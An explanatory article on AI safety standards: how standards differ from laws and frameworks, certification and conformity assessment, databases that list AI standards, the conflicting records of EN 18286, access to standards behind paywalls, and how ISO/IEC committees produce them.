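# Repositories of AI safety standards across national, international and industry frameworks

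## What counts as an AI safety standard

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety standards are documents in which recognised bodies set agreed rules, guidelines or test methods for keeping AI systems from doing harm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of them, usually jointly under the label ISO/IEC. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing others to support the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Some industries, such as car making, had safety standards long before machine learning and now apply them to products that contain it.

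People also use the word "standard" for laws, government guidance, statements of principle and the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, tracks well over a thousand AI policy initiatives, most of them non-binding. Depending on the type of document, a company that ignores it may face a fine, lose a certificate or suffer no consequence.

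### Standards, laws, frameworks and policies

A document counts as a standard because of how people agreed on it. Under an early edition of ISO's guide to standards terminology (ISO, 1976), a standard had to be available to the public, though not necessarily free (ISO sells most of its texts), and based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. The affected parties had to cooperate in drafting it and reach consensus or general approval, and a recognised national, regional or international body had to approve it. A document that met these conditions was a standard even if it was called a "recommendation", the name the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) still uses for its standards. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

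A law can take effect without consensus among the people it affects. The EU AI Act, for example, binds any company that places an AI system on the EU market, and violations can bring fines of up to 7% of global turnover.

A voluntary framework offers organisations a method they can choose to use. The best-known example for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. Despite the agency's name, the framework is guidance rather than a formal standard. NIST consulted widely on the text, but no committee of national delegations voted on it, and there is no certificate for following it.

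An ethical framework sets out general values such as fairness or transparency and contains no testable requirements. The OECD AI Principles, for example, commit governments to a view of what good AI looks like, but an auditor could not use them to pass or fail a particular system.

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, publish policies on which dangers they will test for and what safeguards they will add. These policies can be more specific than any published standard on the same subject, but they are not standards, because a single company writes each one without the outside agreement that a standard requires. The company can also amend its policy unless a law or contract prevents it.

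### What standards contain

*Types of standards*, a short guide from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ten kinds, from terminology to interfaces between products. Most AI standards fall into four kinds.

Vocabulary standards define terms, so that a buyer and a supplier who both write "robustness" into a contract mean the same thing. Test-method standards describe how to measure a property, including how to draw samples and in what order to run the tests, but they need not contain a pass mark. Product standards set requirements that a product must meet to be fit for its purpose. Management-system standards set requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, such as who approves a new system and who reviews it when something goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard for AI. Its certificate covers how a company manages AI, so a company can hold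 a valid one and still ship a model that performs badly.

Test methods for AI are hard to write. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that standardisation assumes independent laboratories can apply the same method and get consistent results. Many AI models give different outputs each time they run on the same input. Engineers can suppress this variation by fixing random seeds and software versions, but then the test no longer resembles the conditions in which the product runs. A usable standard would have to state how much variation is acceptable and how to measure it. This difficulty may partly explain why organisational standards for AI arrived before a full set of agreed tests.

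Standards also differ in scope. A horizontal standard applies to AI systems in any industry, and a sector standard applies to one industry or product type. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a horizontal standard cannot set meaningful performance thresholds, because tolerance for error depends on the setting. For example, the share of cases a system may acceptably miss is higher in online content moderation than in medical diagnosis support. They propose that horizontal standards define the families of tests and the form of the evidence, while sector standards set the thresholds. A general robustness standard might specify how to test a model on unfamiliar data, and a clinical standard would set how many sick patients the model may miss. The proposal depends on sector committees writing their standards.

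### Shall, should, may and can

Drafters of standards choose their verbs from a controlled list. As Bisconti and Galisai set it out, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Take an invented clause on record keeping:

- "The provider shall log every automated decision." A provider without logs does not conform.
- "The provider should keep the logs for two years." A provider that deletes them after one year still conforms, though an auditor might ask why.
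- "The provider may store the logs with a contractor." The standard allows this arrangement.
- "Logs can reveal personal data." This is a statement of fact and asks nothing of anyone.

Drafters also label each clause normative, meaning part of what the standard prescribes, or informative, meaning background.

Whether an organisation can be certified against a standard depends on whether its wording sets requirements or only makes recommendations. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* divides management-system standards (MSS) into Type A, which cont ​ain requirements, sometimes alongside recommendations, and Type B, which contain only recommendations or supporting information. Organisations can be certified only against Type A. ISO lists the AI management-system standard as Type A, and a document still in development, on societal concerns and ethical considerations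 in AI, as Type B. The second document will also go through a standards committee, so committee approval does not show that a document contains testable requirements, and a reader has to check for both.

### How a voluntary document gains force

The simplest way to make a standard binding is through a contract. A hospital buying diagnostic software can require bidders to follow a named standard, and the winning bidder is then contractually obliged to do so. Government purchasing works the same way on a larger scale. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline, but gives no figures for how often.

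Certification adds commercial pressure even where no contract mentions a standard, because once some suppliers have a certificate, buyers may begin to doubt suppliers without one. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits, so the holder has to keep up the practices it was certified for.

Legislators can also attach legal consequences to a standard. Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even when the facts alleged are true. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, ending that act's legal benefit for following either document, though neither had changed.

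The European Union has a more developed version of this technique, the harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must treat the product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers until someone proves otherwise. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities. Only a cited standard has this effect. Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers a requirement, and a company may prove compliance some other way. ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide the presumption. The Commission found that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the AI Act requires, and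 asked for a new European standard instead. Dhiman describes treating a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance as "a category error with liability consequences".

Voluntary standards can matter in court. A negligence plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard is some evidence of what careful firms do. Compliance usually helps a defendant but is not conclusive. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned the crews about. The trade had no general custom of carrying radios, but the court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care. A court could similarly find an AI developer negligent even if it had passed an audit against a standard, particularly if the standard had fallen behind what developers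 knew.

### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as any procedure for showing whether something meets stated requirements. The procedure can apply to a product, a process, an organisation, a person, a body of data or a claim, and the result can be that the requirements are not met.

Types of assessment differ mainly in who does the checking. In first-party assessment, the organisation checks itself or its own product, even if it hires an outside consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a customer auditing a supplier. ISO/IEC also include regulators enforcing product laws to protect consumers in this category. Third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

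Each kind of checking can end in a written statement. A first party issues a declaration, often known as a self-declaration, and an independent third party issues a certification. The vocabulary has no word for a second party's statement. Bisconti and Galisai describe the routes in EU product law as running from a provider's own internal control to full quality assurance with third-party involvement. A self-declaration is cheaper and faster, but the party doing the checking also has the most to gain from a good result. ISO/IEC caution that any such statement, including a certificate, conveys assurance but does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

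ISO/IEC use "verification" for confirming that a claim about past results is true, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. "The model found 95% of tumours in last year's trial" needs verification, while "The model will work in rural clinics" needs validation. For AI, the second kind of claim is often harder to support, because the patients and equipment in those clinics may differ from those in the trial. Engineers often define the terms differently. Bisconti and Galisai, for instance, apply verification to the product itself and validation to how well the product fits its purpose.

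ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone against them. Its *Conformity assessment* page refers readers to external certification bodies, so "ISO-certified" means that another organisation issued a certificate against an ISO standard. Accreditation gives buyers a reason to trust that organisation. An accreditation body examines the certification body and attests that it is competent and impartial for a given type of work. The accreditation body's authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance. Accreditation does not directly assess any AI product, but it makes it harder to buy a certificate without being assessed. The EU AI Act has a similar layer for notified bodies, which national authorities designate to carry out third-party checks. Under *Article 32* of the Act, a body that meets the criteria in the relevant harmonised standards is itself presumed to meet the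 Act's requirements for notified bodies.

### Two meanings of safety

Engineers use "safety" to mean freedom from unacceptable risk, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO and IEC give their committees a similar definition, and the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 refers to the absence of unreasonable risk. For a stated use in a stated environment, engineers list what could go wrong, estimate each risk and reduce it to a tolerable level. Some risk always remains. A warehouse robot that fails to see a worker is unsafe in this sense.

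Frontier AI developers mostly use "safety" to mean preventing severe misuse and loss of control. Misuse includes using a model to help build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct. A general-purpose model has no single stated use from which to derive a list of hazards, so developers start from what the model can do and test whether its safeguards hold. A chatbot that accurately answers a question about nerve agents is unsafe in this sense, even though it has not malfunctioned.

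The two meanings overlap, since both concern serious harm, but a document written for one may offer little on the other. For example, Article 40 of the EU AI Act allows harmonised standards for both general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems, the category with the heaviest duties under the Act, but the European Commission says the standards now in development focus on high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. NIST's framework is broader than either meaning because it lists "safe" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as privacy and fairness.

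### Five documents sorted

The table applies these distinctions to five documents that often appear together in discussions of AI standards. Only ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 26262 are standards in the strict sense, and ISO 26262 covers vehicle electronics with or without AI. The entries for ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act draw on Dhiman's comparison. A statement of applicability lists the controls an organisation has adopted, with reasons. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

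| Document | Author | Legal force | What it governs | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | ISO and IEC | Voluntary; certification available | An organisation's system for managing AI | Certificate, statement of applicability, audit trail |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | NIST, a US government agency | Voluntary; no certification | The management of risk across an AI system's life | Internal records and self-declared alignment |
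| EU AI Act (2024) | European Parliament and Council | Binding law | AI systems, by intended purpose, and the companies that supply or use them | Technical documentation and conformity assessment |
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | OECD member governments | Not legally binding | The values that governments and AI organisations should uphold | None for a particular system |
| ISO 26262 (second edition 2018) | ISO | Voluntary; often a contractual demand on suppliers | Functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | Safety case with supporting analyses and test results |

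## Databases that collect AI standards

No single register covers every AI standard. ISO, IEC, ITU and other standards bodies each keep a catalogue of their own documents, which mainly helps readers who already know which body to check. Repositories combine entries from several bodies and let readers search them by industry, topic or stage of development. Most hold descriptions and links but not the standards themselves, because many standards bodies sell their texts. Readers therefore rely on the person who wrote the entry to have described the standard accurately and checked it recently.

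### The ITU database

The broadest collection is probably the AI Standards Exchange Database, which ITU runs with other standards bodies. The idea came from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 United Nations agreement that proposed an exchange for information about AI standards. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, ISO, IEC and ITU jointly proposed the database at a summit in India in October 2024. It opened in July 2025 with over 700 standards and technical reports from those three bodies, IEEE (a professional association of engineers) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. By June 2026, the *AI Standards Exchange Database* website listed more than 870.

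Visitors can filter entries by industry, application and "human-AI activity", meaning the human task that an AI system automates. Each entry gives the issuing body, the responsible committee, an abstract, a date and a status. ITU sorts the entries into seven types, including international standards, national standards, technical reports and guides. It lists drafts alongside documents in force. None of the fields ITU describes records whether a document has legal effect anywhere.

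Each entry in the database links to a page where the reader can download the document or find out how to buy it. The database itself stores no texts. ITU relies on standards bodies to supply the entries, and *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions* invited any of them to apply through an online form. ITU also planned a committee of contributing bodies to oversee updates and decide which fields an entry must have.

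### The UK Hub and the OECD catalogue

The UK's AI Standards Hub opened in October 2022. Its founders were the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which specialises in measurement. Before the opening, they held workshops with more than 140 people, many of whom said they could not tell which standards existed or which applied to them. The founders built a database in response. According to the Hub's *Introduction to the AI Standards Database*, the database began with nearly 300 entries from 15 bodies.

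The Hub's entries link to the full text on the issuing body's website, but they give more detail on status than ITU's do. They show whether a standard is a pre-draft, a draft or published, whether it is horizontal or specific to a sector, and whether it is a harmonised standard in the EU or a designated standard, the British equivalent. Users can filter for free-to-read texts and drafts open to public comment, and can follow a standard to receive a message when its status changes.

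The British government commissioned an independent review of the Hub's six-month pilot, which ended in March 2023 with 346 entries in the database. The review, *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), reported an estimated 6,000 or more searches and widespread praise for the database, especially for its filters and its information on standards' stages of development. Of the 28 people who rated the Hub's resources in a survey, 61% gave them at least six out of ten.

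The survey had only 29 respondents, or 3.34% of the Hub's registered users, and the reviewers warned that uninterested users were less likely to answer. The government department that funded the Hub also ran the survey and the 16 interviews. Most interviewees said the Hub was too new for them to judge whether it had affected adoption of standards. The review shows that people used the database and that respondents mostly liked it, but it cannot show that any company followed more standards as a result. No one appears to have published a comparable study of the other repositories.

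By 23 November 2026 the AI Standards Hub had closed its website for a transition, saying it would "reopen soon" but giving no date. The Hub announced that NPL and BSI would take over the leadership, while the Alan Turing Institute stepped back to focus on AI for national resilience. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, had joined the partnership in March.

The closure could also affect the OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, which lists standards alongside software tools and ways of measuring AI systems. *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* describes an arrangement in which the Hub supplies published standards that deal specifically with AI. The Hub leaves out drafts and "AI-enabling" standards on related subjects such as data and cybersecurity. It also promised to add new standards as they came out.

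Neither organisation appears to have explained publicly what the closure means for the catalogue. Entries that the OECD already holds can stay, but while the Hub is closed someone else may have to add new standards and correct old entries. If nobody does, the catalogue will slowly go out of date, and visitors may be unable to tell.

The OECD also runs a policy navigator covering more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. It is more useful for finding government AI strategies than for finding technical standards. In September 2026, its page *AI initiatives from International Organization for Standardization (ISO)* listed only three of the many AI documents ISO has published: ISO/IEC 42001, a guide to AI risk management and a guide for company boards.

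### European and American registers

StandICT.eu is an EU-funded project that pays European experts to take part in standards work on information technology. Entries in its repository give an abstract, a topic, the standards body and the names of any funded experts, with their role in the drafting group. This is more useful to someone who wants to contact the people writing a standard than to a company that needs to know whether the standard is finished.

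CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, keeps a catalogue of the standards it is writing. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) directed readers to it for standards still in development. The catalogue should be among the first to reflect a change because the committee maintains it, but it covers only that committee's programme. It also cannot give the public free use of unfinished texts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin about participation in the committee, warned that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and referred readers to their national standards bodies.

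The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a database of the standards it has recognised for medical devices. Manufacturers can support an application to the FDA by declaring that their device follows one of these standards. The agency has recognised well over a thousand, most of them unrelated to AI. Users can search by standards body, document number or type of device. Each entry gives the edition, whether the FDA recognises all or only part of it, and, where a newer edition exists, how long the agency will accept the older one. Like the other databases, it does not hold the texts, but it is a primary source on their legal effect because the FDA itself grants the recognition.

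### Collections of laws and risks

Some databases that turn up in searches for AI standards contain few or none. One is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It collects laws, regulations and other governance documents, with a heavy emphasis on the United States. CSET tags each document by the risks it addresses and the methods it uses, such as disclosure rules or licensing. Because laws are generally free to copy, AGORA can include a document's text as well as a summary.

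The MIT AI Risk Repository lists things that could go wrong with AI. It began in August 2024 with 777 risks drawn from 43 earlier classifications and passed 1,600 in 2025. It classifies each risk by subject and by cause: whether a person or an AI system brings it about, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. An entry might describe a model leaking personal data, but it will not contain a requirement that prevents the leak. A developer could use the repository to list hazards, then consult a standards database for ways to control them.

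### One standard in several registers

The history of the European standard EN 18286 shows how far registers can disagree. The standard sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, and it is the first that CEN and CENELEC completed in support of the EU AI Act. During 2026, the members of CEN and CENELEC approved the text, the standards bodies published it, and the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. These three steps are easy to confuse, but only the citation creates a presumption of conformity.

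The table compares seven records. The earliest comes from iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a sales catalogue entry. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) are announcements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the German standards body's sales page, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a repository entry. Digital Policy Alert tracks digital regulation around the world. The last record is the European Parliament's.

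| Record | Date | Approval or publication | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTeh Standards | 22 June 2026 | Vote closed 11 June; "Not Published" | "Not Harmonized" |
| BSI | 23 July 2026 | Published | Provides presumption of conformity |
| CEN-CENELEC | 30 July 2026 | Published | "Harmonized" |
| DIN | September 2026 edition | Available to pre-order | None given |
| Digital Policy Alert | Timeline to 14 October 2026 | Adopted 12 July | "In force" from 14 October |
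| European Parliament Research | 21 October 2026 | Published in October | Harmonised |
| StandICT.eu | None given | None given | None given |

Publication in the Official Journal determines whether a harmonised standard has legal effect. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared there on 14 October 2026 and made EN 18286 applicable as a harmonised standard. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a Spanish trade report, dates the Commission's announcement of the citation to 19 October. BSI had therefore advertised a presumption of conformity almost twelve weeks before it existed. The error probably did little harm, because the AI Act's first rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. After that date, a similar error could leave a company that bought the standard without the legal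 protection it expected.

The label "harmonised" is a poor guide to a standard's status. Under EU law, a standard is harmonised if it was adopted at the Commission's request, whether or not the Commission has cited it. EN 18286 therefore became harmonised when CEN and CENELEC adopted it, and CEN-CENELEC could correctly use the word in July, as EVS does for the Estonian edition. But iTeh Standards apparently used "Not Harmonized" to mean that the Commission had not yet cited the standard. A reader comparing the two labels could not tell whether the standard's status had changed or the sources were using the word differently.

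The sources also give different dates for EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* puts the approval in June, which fits iTeh's closing date for the vote, while Digital Policy Alert gives 12 July for adoption. They may have recorded different steps in the same procedure. European Parliament Research's "published in October" must refer to the citation in the Official Journal, since the standard was already on sale. Digital Policy Alert's use of "in force", a natural term for a law, could mislead readers because no company has to follow the standard.

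A buyer could have received the wrong document. In June, iTeh's page for the unpublished standard offered buyers an immediate PDF download, but the sample on the page came from the October 2025 draft. That draft carried a warning that it was not a European Standard and could change without notice.

### What a good entry records

Six fields would have prevented most of these confusions. Filled in for EN 18286, they look like this:

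| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | EN 18286:2026, which replaces the draft prEN 18286:2025; national editions include DIN EN 18286 and BS EN 18286:2026 |
| Stage | Approved in June 2026; published in July 2026 |
| Scope | Quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones, in any sector |
| Legal effect | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026; presumption of conformity for the AI Act requirements it covers |
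| Access | On sale from national standards bodies; German edition from €149.80 |
| Date checked | 21 October 2026, when European Parliament Research last updated its page |

The entry for legal effect should also name the provisions that the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC ties EN 18286 mainly to Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. BSI's phrase "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" could lead a company to think that one standard was enough for the whole law. A company that follows only EN 18286 still has to show separately that it meets the Act's requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy. The draft included an Annex ZA, which showed how its contents relate to the Act's requirements. Repository compilers could take the list of provisions from an annex like this.

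The date of an entry is the easiest field to add and possibly the most valuable. An entry written on 22 June that called EN 18286 unpublished was correct then but wrong five weeks later. A reader who saw the date would know to check again.

Even in a database with good fields, a keyword search can miss documents when an agency changes its vocabulary, as NIST has done. To find out whether two standards have the same requirements, a reader also needs a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one document to those of another.

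### Why the totals cannot be compared

ITU's total of 870 entries and the UK Hub's total of 346 are not directly comparable. The Hub's figure dates from 2023 and includes general standards on subjects such as data management. ITU's figure is three years newer and includes technical reports and other publications that set no requirements. Both include drafts. The OECD catalogue takes only the Hub's published, AI-specific entries, so its total for the Hub's collection would be smaller.

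Drafts and reports can make up much of a database's list of standards. In May 2025, AI Standards Hub's *CENELEC European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization* listed unfinished projects alongside technical reports and numbered committee papers, including one on "AI-enhanced Nudging". StandICT.eu's repository page *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* labels a draft technical report a "Standard", although, according to its abstract, the document contains no guidance or requirements and will not lead to a presumption of conformity.

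National editions also inflate the numbers. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, and those members must adopt each European standard unchanged as a national standard. The British edition of EN 18286 has its own page, BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), and Germany and Estonia also have editions. A database that listed every national edition could hold 35 entries for a single text. The standard's draft can add more, since both DIN and iTeh Standards list it separately from the final version.

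Even the growth of a single database is hard to interpret. The total in ITU's database rose by about 170 in its first year, but ITU was inviting new contributors at the time. The rise could come from new standards, older standards from bodies that had just joined, or both. A meaningful count would include each text once and report published standards, drafts and technical reports separately.

### Paying to read a standard

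A repository can help someone find EN 18286 but does not provide its text. DIN charges from €149.80 for the German edition and the same for the superseded draft. A company that needs several standards has to pay for each one, sometimes before it can tell whether the document applies to its product. Free descriptions offer limited help. For example, the abstract of EN 18286 on both StandICT.eu and iTeh Standards explains who the standard is for but not what its clauses require.

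ITU and the IETF publish their standards online for free, and IEEE does the same for some of its AI ethics standards. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC mostly sell theirs, often through their national members. Joining a national committee also gives access to work in progress. Luxembourg's standards institute, ILNAS, offers members of its national commission "privileged access" to European and international work on AI standards, according to its data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). But membership takes time, and a small company or a patients' group may have little to spare.

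In March 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union weakened the paywall for harmonised standards. Two non-profits, Right to Know in Ireland and Public.Resource.Org in the United States, which puts legal materials online, had asked the European Commission for copies of four of these standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, arguing that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021, and the non-profits appealed.

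The Court of Justice ruled in their favour. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, including the presumption of conformity. People may also need to read a standard to check whether a product complies. The Court concluded that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, despite the commercial objection, because people must be able to find out what the law is.

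The ruling concerned access to documents held by EU institutions. The Court did not decide that harmonised standards lack copyright, and it did not order CEN or CENELEC to publish them for free. A person or repository that obtains a copy from the Commission may therefore still have no right to post it online. By the Court's reasoning, anyone requesting EN 18286 from the Commission now has a strong case, because the October citation gave the standard legal effect. The case for requesting ISO/IEC 42001 is much weaker because the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act.

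The standards bodies reply that sales pay for their staff, meetings, translation and revisions. If that income fell, they would need more money from governments or from the companies that send experts. Higher participation fees could strengthen the large companies that can already afford to take part. In late 2024, ISO and IEC challenged a Commission decision to release harmonised standards before the General Court.

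Their argument is strongest where a European standard reproduces an international one, because a free European copy could replace sales around the world. It is weaker for a text such as EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote specifically for an EU law. ITU gives its texts away, but it can draw on contributions from governments and member companies.

The dispute over access now extends to how committees write the standards. In May 2025 a complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21 and for the agendas and minutes of its Working Group 2, which DIN names as responsible for EN 18286. The matter went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency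 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

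## International standards bodies and what they have published

Most international AI standards come from ISO and IEC (through a joint committee), ITU, IEEE and the IETF. These bodies differ in who decides on a standard. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, cast by its national standards body. ITU is a United Nations agency whose members are 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. IEEE assembles a group of individuals or organisations to vote on each standard, and at least 75% of the votes must be in favour. Anyone can join the IETF's discussions, and instead of holding formal votes, the chairs of a working group judge whether the participants have reached "rough consensus".

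The joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has the widest AI programme. ISO and IEC created it in 2017 under JTC 1, their information technology committee. JTC 1 draws on more than 4,500 experts, according to its *Strategic Business Plan* (2025). ANSI, the US national standards body, provides SC 42's secretariat, and Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired the committee from the start. SC 42 had 40 published documents and 61 in progress in September 2025, up from 32 and 44 a year earlier, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

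ITU's standards mostly concern telecommunications and multimedia. It also runs focus groups, which explore a subject and write reports that may lead to standards. In July 2026 it launched one on trust and identity for humans and AI agents (Davison, 2026, *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity*). The IETF writes protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data. In 2025 it set up a working group on how a website can signal whether AI developers may use its content.

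### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, took a little over four years from first discussion to publication. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), the committee set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved a project plan a year later. The table shows the standard's progress alongside the stages in the current rules from ISO/IEC (2026). The table's later dates come from AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) and iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023).

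| Stage | What happens | Time under the 2026 rules | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating countries vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees | Plan approved October 2020 |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | No fixed period | 2020 to 2022 |
| Committee draft | Countries comment | 8 to 16 weeks | 2020 to 2022 |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | November 2022 |
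| Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no | 6 weeks | September 2023 |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Within 6 weeks | 18 December 2023 |

A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also commit to providing experts. The working group then writes the draft by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned. The chair decides whether there is consensus, so a determined minority can make the group consider its objections but cannot veto the draft.

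To pass the enquiry and final stages, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes from participating countries in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Votes from countries that take no part in the committee count only towards the limit on votes against. A "no" vote without technical reasons does not count. Nobody can make technical changes to the final draft, so a country that first reads the text at that point can only accept or reject it.

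Ballots and comment periods add up to at least 34 weeks, and drafting takes most of the remaining time. The enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 42001 went out three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its requirements are general enough to apply to chatbots, but experts wrote most of the text before chatbots were in wide use.

Under new rules that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) expected to take effect on 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC cancel any project that does not reach the final-draft stage within 36 months, though they allow one extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC 42001 would have missed the 36-month limit by about four weeks, counting from the AI Standards Hub's first record of the project in August 2020. In the year to September 2025, SC 42 published eight documents and took on 17 new projects. Unless it speeds up, it may have to drop some of these projects.

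Committees can publish two other kinds of document more quickly than a full standard. A technical specification can contain requirements but can skip the enquiry vote. A technical report cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so it needs only a simple majority. Both carry an ISO/IEC number, so a buyer has to check for the letters TS or TR to tell them from a full standard.

### Links to the sector committees

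SC 42 writes AI standards for every industry, while the committees for cars, medical devices and machinery know how those products fail. ISO and IEC connect them in two ways, the weaker of which is a liaison. It lets one committee read another's drafts, send a representative and comment, but not vote. ISO lists more than 70 committees with access to SC 42's documents, including those for medical equipment, robotics, machinery safety and financial services. Access is not always mutual. The committee behind ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, can read SC 42's documents, but ISO does not list it among the committees whose documents SC 42 can read.

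A joint working group is a stronger link, because experts from both committees write one text and both committees must agree to it. SC 42 had six of these groups in September 2025, covering software testing, health informatics, functional safety, language processing, conformity assessment and finance. The functional-safety group is writing the TS 22440 series, which follows a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists a healthcare part for the committee's vocabulary among the health group's projects.

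Outside organisations can also become liaisons if they are non-profit. Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the OECD have the highest category of liaison status, which lets them propose projects and nominate experts. An AI company cannot be a liaison, so its staff join through a national standards body or a trade association that has liaison status.

### The main documents

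Five of SC 42's publications can be used together. An organisation can take its terms from the first, use the next two to study risks and effects, and build the management system that the fourth requires. The fifth is for the certification body that audits the organisation.

| Document | Function | Can an organisation be certified against it? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | Defines AI terms and concepts | No |
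| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | Guidance on managing AI risks, adapted from the general risk standard ISO 31000 | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Requirements for an AI management system | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Requirements for bodies that audit and certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | No; accreditation bodies use it to assess certifiers |

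DIN's *Information technology* lists a second amendment to the AI vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, with work starting in October 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 has not changed since 2023, although several national bodies have reissued it. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), in July 2024. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text as a European standard in 2026, but this did not give it a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) has the same requirements as the 2023 edition, and BSI offers refunds to customers who bought both by mistake.

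IEEE's 7000 series starts from ethical concerns. IEEE 7000-2021 describes a process for identifying the values of people affected by a system and turning them into design requirements. Other standards in the series cover narrower subjects, such as transparency (7001), privacy (7002), algorithmic bias (7003) and fail-safe design (7009). IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different audiences, so a buyer can specify one level for users and another for accident investigators. It does not specify which level is enough for a given product.

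### Inside ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out its requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same headings as ISO's standards for quality, environmental and information-security management. A company already certified to one of those standards can add AI to its existing audits and procedures.

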